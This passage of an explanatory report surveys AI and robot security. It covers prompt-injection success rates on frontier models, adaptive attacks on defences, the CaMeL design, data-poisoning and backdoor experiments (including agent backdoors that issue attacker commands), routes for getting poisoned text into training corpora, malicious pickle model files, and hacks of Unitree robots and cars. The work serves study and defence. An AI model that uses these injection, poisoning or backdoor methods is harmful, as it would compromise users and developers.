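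These tests favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, chose whichever attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, and in the tests of filters let the attacker see how confident the filter was. They tested whether a defence could hold at all, and did not measure how much harder it made an attack. A filter that a specialist can beat may still stop most amateurs, and Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited part of a wider defence. Their results show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks does not prove a defence is secure.

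On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The humans had an advantage, since hundreds of them tried and only one had to succeed. Even so, a company that runs only automated tests is likely to miss weaknesses that a crowd would find.

The 2026 competition tested one defence of this kind, Meta's SecAlign, against human attackers. SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, was one of 13 targets, and the Claude and GPT models both did notably better than it did.

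### Figures for newer models

Companies' own reports suggest that models became much harder to fool during 2026. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Rows from different tests are not comparable.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code | 0% in 200 attempts |
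| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Writing code, adaptive attacker | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan injection benchmark | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by an automated attacker | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |

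The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5 and adds that attackers beat some competing models as much as 92% of the time. In the 2026 competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but the competition counted every attempt, including beginners' failed experiments, while the benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong.

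An agent's task can affect how vulnerable it is to attack more than which model runs it. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 when it was writing code in a restricted setting. When it operated a computer through the screen, they succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

Later models improved on the same tests. Adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026). The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario, so if 0.41% is a share of attempts, they averaged about 0.8 successes per scenario, probably clustered in a few scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's injection benchmark fell from 5.5%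 for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

Small differences on that benchmark mean little. Mythos 5 scored 2.6% and Fable 5 scored 2.8%, although they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Opus 5 did better than them by 0.6 and 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.2-point gap between them but far less than its 3.5-point improvement on Opus 4.8. Their successors, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards.

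How much these results show depends on whether the attackers could adapt, as they could in the coding test of Fable 5. Developers can more easily master a benchmark made from stored attacks. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that Mythos Preview's failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, built from the 2025 challenge, was still close to zero after 100 attempts. A year earlier, ten attempts broke nearly every scenario on most models. Some of that improvement is surely real, but after the 2026 competition Gray Swan also gave developers the attacks that had worked on their own models, and a developer who trains against known attacks will do well against them later. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked just as good against stored attacks.

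OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models through self-play, in which it improves by repeated practice. GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time in August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, which use hidden instructions, the success rate was 3.77% against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. As in the 2025 challenge, indirect attacks worked far more often than direct ones.

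Opus 5 has the best result in the table, with no failures in 129 browser scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, and new attacks may do better than the ones Anthropic used. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and one product's perfect score on one set of tests does not refute that.

Each of these figures either dates from August 2026 or earlier, or concerns a model that was not the newest by December. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra.

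*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes four kinds of automated jailbreak attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attackers made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests. The models refused most of the time, but persistent attacks still got harmful answers from all three. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judging models agreed that the answer was harmful. This reduces a problem that Nasr and colleagues point out, that an attack can fool the automated judge as well as the target, although the five judges may share a blind spot.

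New models do not always do better than earlier ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The extra safety instructions Anthropic gives the model on its own website improved its behaviour, but businesses that build on the model directly have to supply their own instructions.

### Limiting the damage when an attack succeeds

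An agent's owner can assume that some attack will eventually fool the model, and design the rest of the system to limit the damage. David C, for example, advises giving a model no more privileges than the stranger whose text it is reading. Dziemian and colleagues also call for such protections, but their competition tested models without them, so it can't show how well the protections work.

The most thorough approach keeps untrusted text from influencing decisions about what to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that does this with two models and some ordinary software. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send meeting notes to the address in Ana's last email.

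1. A planning model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program: find Ana's last email, extract the address, send the notes there.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before anything leaves the system, the software checks it against a policy, such as a rule that meeting notes may go only to people who attended.

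An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the planning model finished the program without seeing the email. The instruction could still make the reading model return the attacker's address, so the policy check is necessary.

An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking jobs that Nasr and colleagues also used, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. CaMeL gives the owner a guarantee about which actions the agent can take, and the guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker writes. MELON also sat outside the model, but it relied on the model's behaviour, which attackers could change. CaMeL's final safeguard is ordinary code that does not interpret the attacker's text as instructions.

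The guarantee depends on the quality of the policies, which someone has to write for every tool. The design is also less suited to some jobs. For example, if a user says "do whatever the email from my accountant asks", nobody can write the program before reading the email.

Removing permissions is simpler and cheaper. In one of the competition's attacks, hidden text tried to make a home assistant open a garage door. The assistant doesn't need control of the door while it is reading messages, and without that control it can't open the door even if the text fools the model. If an agent can read files and send them anywhere, an attacker who fools it may steal all of them.

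But the method works less well against the harmful actions the organisers chose, which were close to the agent's real work. A coding agent has to be able to change code, which is all an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. In the contract-deadline scenario, an assistant without permission to alter the mailbox could not have marked the message as read, but it could still have left the deadline out of the summary, and the user would still have missed it. CaMeL would not reliably prevent this either, because its reading model has to write the summary from text that includes the attacker's.

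For actions like these, owners often rely on a person to approve what the agent does. This can fail because successful attacks in the 2026 competition usually left the agent's final answer looking normal. A log of the agent's actions would show what it did, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for most people to check. An approval request is more useful if ordinary software writes it and shows the action itself, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, instead of the agent's description. Even then, a person who has to approve fifty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

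## Experiments with poisoned training data and altered model files

Data poisoning changes the model itself, so one attack can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a prompt injection affects a model only while the attacker's text is in its input. To poison a model, an attacker needs only a way to get text into the developer's training data, not access to the developer's computers.

### How planted text changes a model

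Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, called a corpus, most of it from the web. At each point in the text, the training software adjusts the weights to make the token that comes next more likely. The software treats an attacker's text like any other. If gibberish follows a certain phrase in enough documents, the model learns to write gibberish after that phrase. Developers then post-train the model on example conversations and reward it for good answers, which may or may not undo what it learned from the attacker's text.

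Bad data can also make a model worse at everything, whereas a backdoor affects it only when the trigger appears. The general damage depends on what share of the data is bad. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured it with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing evenly among 50. They found that the relative rise in perplexity roughly follows

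P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1 ≈ *C* *ε*ᵃ,

where *ε* is the poisoned share of the training text, and *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and the length of training. A fixed number of bad documents therefore does less general damage in a larger corpus. A backdoor may not weaken in the same way, probably because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger and so does little to correct what the model has learned about it.

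### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure backdoor attacks, too, by the share of training data poisoned. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, and the effects of three of their four attacks lasted through post-training. But 0.1% of a large corpus is hundreds of millions of tokens, which few attackers could plant.

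*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether poisoning a larger model takes more poisoned documents. The researchers, mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and ran every combination three times. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

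Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short made-up keyword (the trigger) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the keyword and normal text otherwise. They chose this goal because they could measure it without any post-training.

The researchers gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what the models wrote. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was clearly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended with a rise of more than 200, while 100 documents failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of documents needed can fairly be called "near-constant", though the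 size of the effect varied. A graph published by Anthropic shows a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German. They saw it again when they fine-tuned (further trained) two finished chatbots, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. In the Llama tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning data is harder for outsiders to reach than the web, but developers often buy it from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

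Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their largest model was also far smaller than the leading commercial models, and writing gibberish is easy to learn.

### Whether 250 documents are enough for a harmful backdoor

Later experiments give mixed support to the rule that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make an agent secretly call a tool while giving the user its usual answer. Success again depended on this number, but when poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones, the agent also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

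Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the main counter-evidence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into command-line agents through three stages of clean post-training. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would let the attacker run software on the user's machine. One version used a rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other used ordinary text already on the target's computers. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any worked.

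| Poisoned documents | Runs | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Five, across all sizes and both triggers | 0% in every run |
| 2,500 | Four, across all sizes and both triggers | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | One for each size, rare trigger | 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from smallest to largest |
| About 500,000 | Three, largest size, rare trigger | 10.5% on average |
| About 500,000 | Three, largest size, ordinary trigger | 92.7% on average |

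Document length explains part of the gap between these results and the 250-document finding. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the earlier study by Souly and colleagues. But 2,500 of the shorter documents still had almost no effect, even though they contain slightly more text in total than the 250 longer ones. Training a model to take a harmful action that persists through post-training seems to require far more poison than training it to produce gibberish.

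How much more is unclear, because the results vary a lot by chance. The middle-sized model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents but averaged 4.0% over three runs with about ten times as many, even though those documents made up a larger share of its corpus.

Larger models were easier to poison. With the ordinary trigger and about 500,000 documents, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. The largest commercial models would be even more vulnerable if that trend continued, but the experiments stop at 4 billion parameters. Counting 32 tries as one makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. The largest model issued the command in 50.9% of individual tries with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. But the attacker needs only one success, and an agent in daily use might encounter the trigger many times.

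### What it costs to get text into a corpus

These researchers all put the poison directly into their own training data, but an outsider has to get it there through the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do this.

An experiment by Carlini and colleagues exploited the way researchers share large image collections. To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, a collection's maintainers often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the listed domains expire, and anyone who buys one can replace its pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a private simulation, swapping 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Carlini and colleagues also bought some of the expired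 domains and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The other method targeted the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers use as training data. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule. Vandalism added just before a snapshot would stay in it permanently, even if an editor removed it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, although they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

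After their warning, the maintainers of six image collections published a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture, so that users can reject any that have changed. This check also rejects many harmless images, because websites resize and recompress them. In one collection, 2.9 million of the original pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints. The researchers checked two of the collections for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none.

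For text, website comments are another way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

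0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

That estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The simulated comments averaged 38 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment. At the same inclusion rate, the 500,000 documents behind Hu and colleagues' best result would require about 370 million pages. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their figure also leaves out spam protection that isn't visible in a saved copy of a page. But an attacker who owns popular websites could plant longer texts and would not need comment sections. Anthropic similarly argues that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion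 of one page could make it longer.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

### Whether later training removes the poison

Post-training barely affected Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor, which succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. It had a larger effect in an experiment by Graf and colleagues, who planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, the planted text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 points after pretraining but only 2.6 points after post-training. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

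The trigger may explain the difference. Post-training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about companies, but examples without the trigger provide little training signal to change its response to the trigger. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the two studies also measured different things.

Further training can even strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors that attackers plant during fine-tuning and that grow stronger during a later, clean stage of reward-based training. Training designed to remove backdoors works better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a method that first plants a harmless backdoor to displace the unknown one, then trains the harmless one away. The first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments,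 and the second removed nearly all the rest. The method worked less well on models with several backdoors.

### Whether owners can find a backdoor

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries.

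Poisoned examples are also hard to find by searching the training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 5,040 harmless examples and 100 poisoned ones written to look like normal training material. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were hard to filter too, because they stated the planted rule in ordinary prose. Sample conversations, which a filter could recognise by their format, succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger.

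Examining the trained model is more promising. A Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct unknown triggers found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in five. The main test covered backdoors with a fixed output, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that produced text resembling the trigger without setting off the backdoor. Such text could give an investigator a place to start. Researchers can practise on *Gaperon* (2025), a family of open models whose makers planted harmless language-switching backdoors.

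Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This advantage is small if the inspection doesn't detect the poisoning. Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical. The permission limits that reduce the damage from prompt injection would also help against poisoning.

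### Model files that run code

The file that contains a downloaded model can also be dangerous. Pickle, a common Python format for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these instructions can call other functions on the computer. A malicious file can therefore run the attacker's code as soon as someone loads it. If an engineer at a robot maker loaded such a file, the attacker could take control of the engineer's workstation, even if the model worked perfectly. Newer formats such as Safetensors store only data.

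*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Pickle-based files are not necessarily malicious, but attackers have uploaded malicious ones to the site. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 5,840 of the files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues counted all the "unsafe" files as harmless in their own tests.

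PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%) in those tests. Some scanners also miss attacks because they fail to open the part of a packaged file that the machine-learning software will load, and one missed every example of an attack that disguised which function the file would call. An older study, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), found that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged 62% of 13,466 files saved by unsafe methods, mainly because it checked only pickle and related formats. That figure is the share of risky files the scanner overlooked, and is a poor guide to how many attacks it would miss.

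Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, compared three scanners on 70 malicious and 65 harmless test cases.

| Scanner | Malicious cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 |

ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it gave none for 48 of the 70 malicious cases. A company that treated "no verdict" as "safe" would have loaded all 48. ModelAudit flagged all the malicious cases, but also nearly all the harmless ones. The researchers built the cases themselves, and many of the harmless ones used features that an attacker could also use, so the false-alarm rates may be lower for typical files.

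Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, works out what a file would do without running it. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. But they designed both the scanner and the benchmark, and an attacker who studied DITTO might find a way around it, as happened with many of the defences against prompt injection.

Owners can instead use a loader that runs only approved operations. *PickleBall* (2025) describes one that refused 51 of 252 harmless models in the paper's own evaluation, and it expects pickle files to remain a risk for the next few years. Accepting only data-only formats such as Safetensors avoids code that runs on loading, but a model with a backdoor in its weights keeps it when saved in those formats.

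## Breaking into robots, vehicles and drones

Researchers usually break into robots and cars through the wireless set-up, the maker's cloud service or the update system, and rarely need to attack the AI model. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that attackers could use 897 of the 1,134 flaws (79.1%) in the group's first analysis over a network or from nearby, and that only 8 required touching the hardware.

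The group found confirmed fixes for 127 of the 255 flaws specific to robots, or about half, compared with 90% of those in AI software. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the true share could be higher. The list also reflects which robots researchers can afford. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE RAS that researchers concentrate on the Chinese maker Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Unitree's long record of flaws is therefore weak evidence that its robots are less secure than ones nobody has examined.

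### UniPwn

During set-up, Unitree's robots receive the name and password of their owner's Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack that uses this Bluetooth connection to take full control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

The attack depends on two mistakes. Unitree encrypted the channel with the same keys in every robot, so anyone who extracted them from one unit could communicate with all the others. The robot also passed the network name and password to its operating system without checking whether they contained commands. Any commands ran as root, the account with unrestricted control of the computer. The flaw confuses data with commands, as in SQL injection, and unlike prompt injection it has a well-known fix. Four models had the flaw because their firmware comes from one codebase, according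 to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

Makris and Finisterre (2025) write in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* that Makris found the flaw in April and that they first contacted Unitree on 14 May. Unitree set up a security email address two weeks later. On 20 July it replied that fixes could take "quarters or years", and soon afterwards it stopped answering. Makris and Finisterre then published the flaw, with demonstration code, while the latest firmware was still vulnerable. Nine days later Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Publication seems to have sped up the repair, but it also gave attackers a working method before owners had a patch. The Nottinghamshire police, who were testing a Go2, may have been among those owners. Makris says that he and Finisterre tried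 to warn the police before publishing, but that the police ignored them.

### The G1 assessment

Alias Robotics examined the G1 in the same period. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) describes dismantling the robot, copying its files and recording its network traffic. He gave its security a B. It had several layers of defence, but some of its encryption keys never changed, and any program on the robot could read sensitive configuration files.

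Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) write in *Cybersecurity AI* that the G1 has the most mature security they had seen in a commercial robot. They also say it has no hard-coded secrets, yet they describe two encryption keys that the whole fleet shares, so their favourable comparison with other robots should be treated with some caution.

The G1 sends data to servers in China without telling its owner, which was the finding that drew the most attention. The researchers intercepted messages, sent about every five minutes, that gave the state of the battery, the position and temperature of the joints, and a list of running services. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also saw that the robot captured sound and images and had software able to stream them, but they write that they could not confirm it sent them. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data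 leaks to China* reports that it did.

The traffic figures are another reason for doubt. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, or about 2.5 kilobits per second, which is far too little for video or even ordinary telephone-quality speech. Mayoral-Vilches also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the same connection, about 400 times higher, and the two figures can't both be averages over the ten minutes. Ten minutes of traffic from one robot also can't rule out recordings sent at other times or through other connections, including one to a third server.

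The team also ran an AI agent on the G1's computer and had it look for ways to attack Unitree's servers. The agent found login credentials stored where any program could read them, but a server refused its anonymous login, and the researchers stopped before trying to break in with the credentials. The test shows that a compromised robot contains material useful for attacking its maker, but it doesn't show whether such an attack would work. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that only AI defenders can keep up with AI attackers. Alias Robotics develops the software behind the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

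### More ways into the same robot

In December 2025, researchers from the Chinese security company Darknavy presented further attacks on the G1 at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. heise's *39C3* reports that the robot's radio remote control used no encryption. Its only real protection was a two-byte setting with 65,536 possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Unitree told the researchers that it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware.

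The G1 also uses ChatGPT to turn spoken requests into actions. The researchers used only spoken requests to make it run system commands as root, a form of prompt injection. In the abstract of their talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao also say that a flaw in the cloud management service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. If so, that flaw was worse than UniPwn, because the attacker did not need to be nearby.

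In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Olivier Laflamme (2026) describes two flaws that he and a colleague found in a week of working on a Go2 robot they had bought themselves. One let an attacker run code through the robot's internal messaging system without logging in. The other involved tampering with stored actions in the owner's phone app.

### UniBLEed and the state of the patches

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and published UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. By then each G1 had its own key for the Bluetooth channel. The robot gave anyone nearby an encrypted copy of the key, which was meant to be harmless because only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. But the cloud decrypted it for any logged-in Unitree user without checking who owned the robot, the same omission that exposed Pudu's and Yarbo's robots.

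With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi set-up code. That code contained a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory reserved for it and overwrites the memory next to it. Laflamme used the flaw to gain root control of the computer that moves the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes a separate flaw in the robot's chatbot service that gives the same control to someone already on the robot's network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists G1 EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable to the Bluetooth attack.

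Unitree handled this report much better than the previous year's. It added the ownership check to its cloud in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him $5,000 for reporting the two attacks. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. Fixing the robots themselves took longer. In late August The Hacker News could not establish which firmware version, if any, contained a fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that version 1.5.5.0, which Unitree released on 1 September, should block the attack, but Laflamme has not checked. An attacker who obtained a robot's key before July may still be able to use it against older firmware.

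*CVE-2026-1442* (2026), by AHA!, a group of security researchers in Austin, reports that Unitree's robots do not verify a digital signature on updates. They accept any update encrypted with a key that an attacker can work out from constants in the software, so an attacker can forge one. AHA! knew of no public method for installing a forged update without the owner noticing. The group did not warn Unitree before publishing, because of the company's past treatment of researchers.

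In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another flaw in the Go2 that lets attackers run commands on its operating system. The flaw is rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and there are no known attacks using it. UniPwn was the same type of flaw, so Unitree had not eliminated this type from its software after a year of attention.

### Whether a robot worm could spread

The discoverers of UniPwn and UniBLEed both describe their attacks as wormable, meaning that one compromised robot could compromise the next without human help. Laflamme demonstrated this on two G1s in one room. The demonstration showed that the attack can pass between G1s with the same firmware, but two robots are too few to show how far it would spread.

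The distance depends on how many other robots each compromised robot infects before somebody cleans it. Call the average *R*. If *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches about

1 / (1 − *R*)

robots in total, or two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. Only if *R* is above 1 can the outbreak keep growing. Bluetooth works over short distances, so a G1 alone in a university lab has an *R* near zero, while one in a warehouse with fifty others could have a high one. Nobody has measured *R* for real deployments. The July cloud fix also broke the exact sequence that Laflamme had demonstrated.

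Official ratings of UniPwn are more cautious than its discoverers' claims. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records a proof of concept but rates the attack as not automatable, perhaps because an attacker must first get within Bluetooth range. Mayoral-Vilches quotes an earlier survey that found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that the robots are safe. Few humanoids were at work outside pilot projects in 2025, so criminals had little to gain from attacking them, and an owner might not notice a robot that was secretly recording.

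### An owner who judged the risk to be low

ZHAW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, bought a G1 for research and decided it was safe to use. Its robotics expert Jorge Pena Queralta explains in ZHAW's *How secure are robots?* that the university controls the robot without Bluetooth, keeps it off the internet and locks it away after use. An offline robot can't send data to China or receive commands from a compromised cloud.

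This is a sensible judgement about exposure, but the argument about Bluetooth is weaker than the rest. UniPwn attacks a service that waits for connections, so the robot can be attacked whenever that service is running, even if the owner never uses it. Pena Queralta acknowledges that the Bluetooth hardware is still there, and that disabling it would mean removing the part or hacking the robot. The university therefore relies on keeping strangers away from the robot, which works in a lab but not for a robot police dog on patrol or a robot in a hotel lobby. An owner who keeps the robot offline also loses remote support and automatic updates.

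### Cars

Carmakers faced these problems a decade earlier. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network and cut its transmission while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. The car's entertainment system accepted commands from the network without a login. From there they replaced the software on a chip connected to the car's controls, because the chip did not check where new software came from. They could disable the brakes only at low speed and turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

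Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and posted owners USB sticks with the update, while the network operator Sprint blocked the traffic that the attack used. Miller and Valasek's takeover of one Jeep could not show how many vehicles were vulnerable. They scanned Sprint's network for vehicles that responded and estimated that up to 471,000 were vulnerable.

More recent attacks often go through websites instead of the car itself. In January 2025 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw in a portal for Subaru employees. They could reset an employee's password without proving who they were, and the portal checked the second login step only in the visitor's browser, where an attacker can switch it off. With the employee's account, they could unlock and start cars across the United States, Canada and Japan, and see a year of each car's movements. They tested it on cars whose owners had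 agreed. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day.

Eaton Zveare found a similar weakness in the dealer portal of another large carmaker, which he did not name, and presented it in August 2025. He could create an administrator account with access to more than 1,000 American dealers, look up a customer by name and link that customer's car to a new phone. The carmaker took about a week to fix it.

An intruder in such a portal can do less to each car than Miller and Valasek did. The intruder can send only the commands the maker offers its customers, such as unlocking the doors, and can't cut the transmission at speed. But the intruder can choose among millions of cars and doesn't need to know how they work inside, so a thief or a stalker would probably prefer the portal.

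The largest regular test of automotive products is Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest in Tokyo where Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative pays researchers for new flaws. In January 2026 contestants demonstrated 76 zero-days and won $1,047,000, compared with 49 zero-days in both 2024 and 2025. More entrants, better tools, or the organisers' choice of targets and prizes could also raise the count, so the products did not necessarily become weaker. But skilled people who prepare for a few months can still find new flaws in fully updated products for a modest reward.

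Many of the targets are chargers and entertainment systems, not whole cars. The French company Synacktiv, for example, took over a Tesla's entertainment system in 2026 through a USB connection. To move the car, an attacker would also need a route from that system to the controls, as in the Jeep hack.

### One cloud service and hundreds of thousands of vacuums

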